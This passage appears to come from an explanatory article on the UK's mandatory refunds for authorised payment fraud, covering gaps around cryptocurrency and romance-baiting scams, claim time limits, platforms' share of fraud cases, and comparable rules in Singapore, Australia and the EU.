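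Fraud may have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses through international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. That increase began before the rules took effect, though, and partly reflects the growth of cryptocurrency.

The gap in the refund rules matters most for romance-baiting scams. When a victim pays through a real cryptocurrency exchange, the rules generally exclude the transfer to the exchange because it goes to the victim's own account. They also don't cover the cryptocurrency the victim then sends to the scammer. Banks therefore have less financial reason to stop these payments than to stop a transfer to a fake landlord.

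Victims also have only 13 months to claim, but investment scams may take 18 months to report on average, according to data from Refundee, a company that represents fraud victims. Its clients may be slower to report than most. Frontier Economics couldn't assess the policy's effect on long scams because it measured the value only of scams reported within six months, so that it could fairly compare the periods before and after the change.

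The firms that carry the conversations don't share the cost of refunds. In the British figures for early 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks. Banks have called for technology and telecom companies to contribute money to fraud prevention. The proposal serves the banks' own interests, but it has some merit, because a platform can remove a fake profile before the scammer contacts anyone, while a bank gets involved only when the victim first makes a payment.

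In June 2026, the UK was still the only country that required refunds for authorised payment fraud, Seers reported for Reuters. Some other governments impose duties on companies without guaranteeing refunds. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes banks and telecom companies cover losses from certain phishing scams if they fail to meet specified duties, but it excludes payments that victims authorised themselves. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 allows the government to place duties on banks, telecom companies and digital platforms, with large fines for breaches.

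Regulators elsewhere in Europe are also pressing companies to do more. The European Commission has accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (PYMNTS, *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections*, 2026). In Ireland, more than 10% of people reported being victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, and the regulator has called on banks to protect customers better (The Irish Times, *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says*, 2026). Britain's rules may change too, since the Payment Systems Regulator scheduled a formal consultation on them for December 2026.
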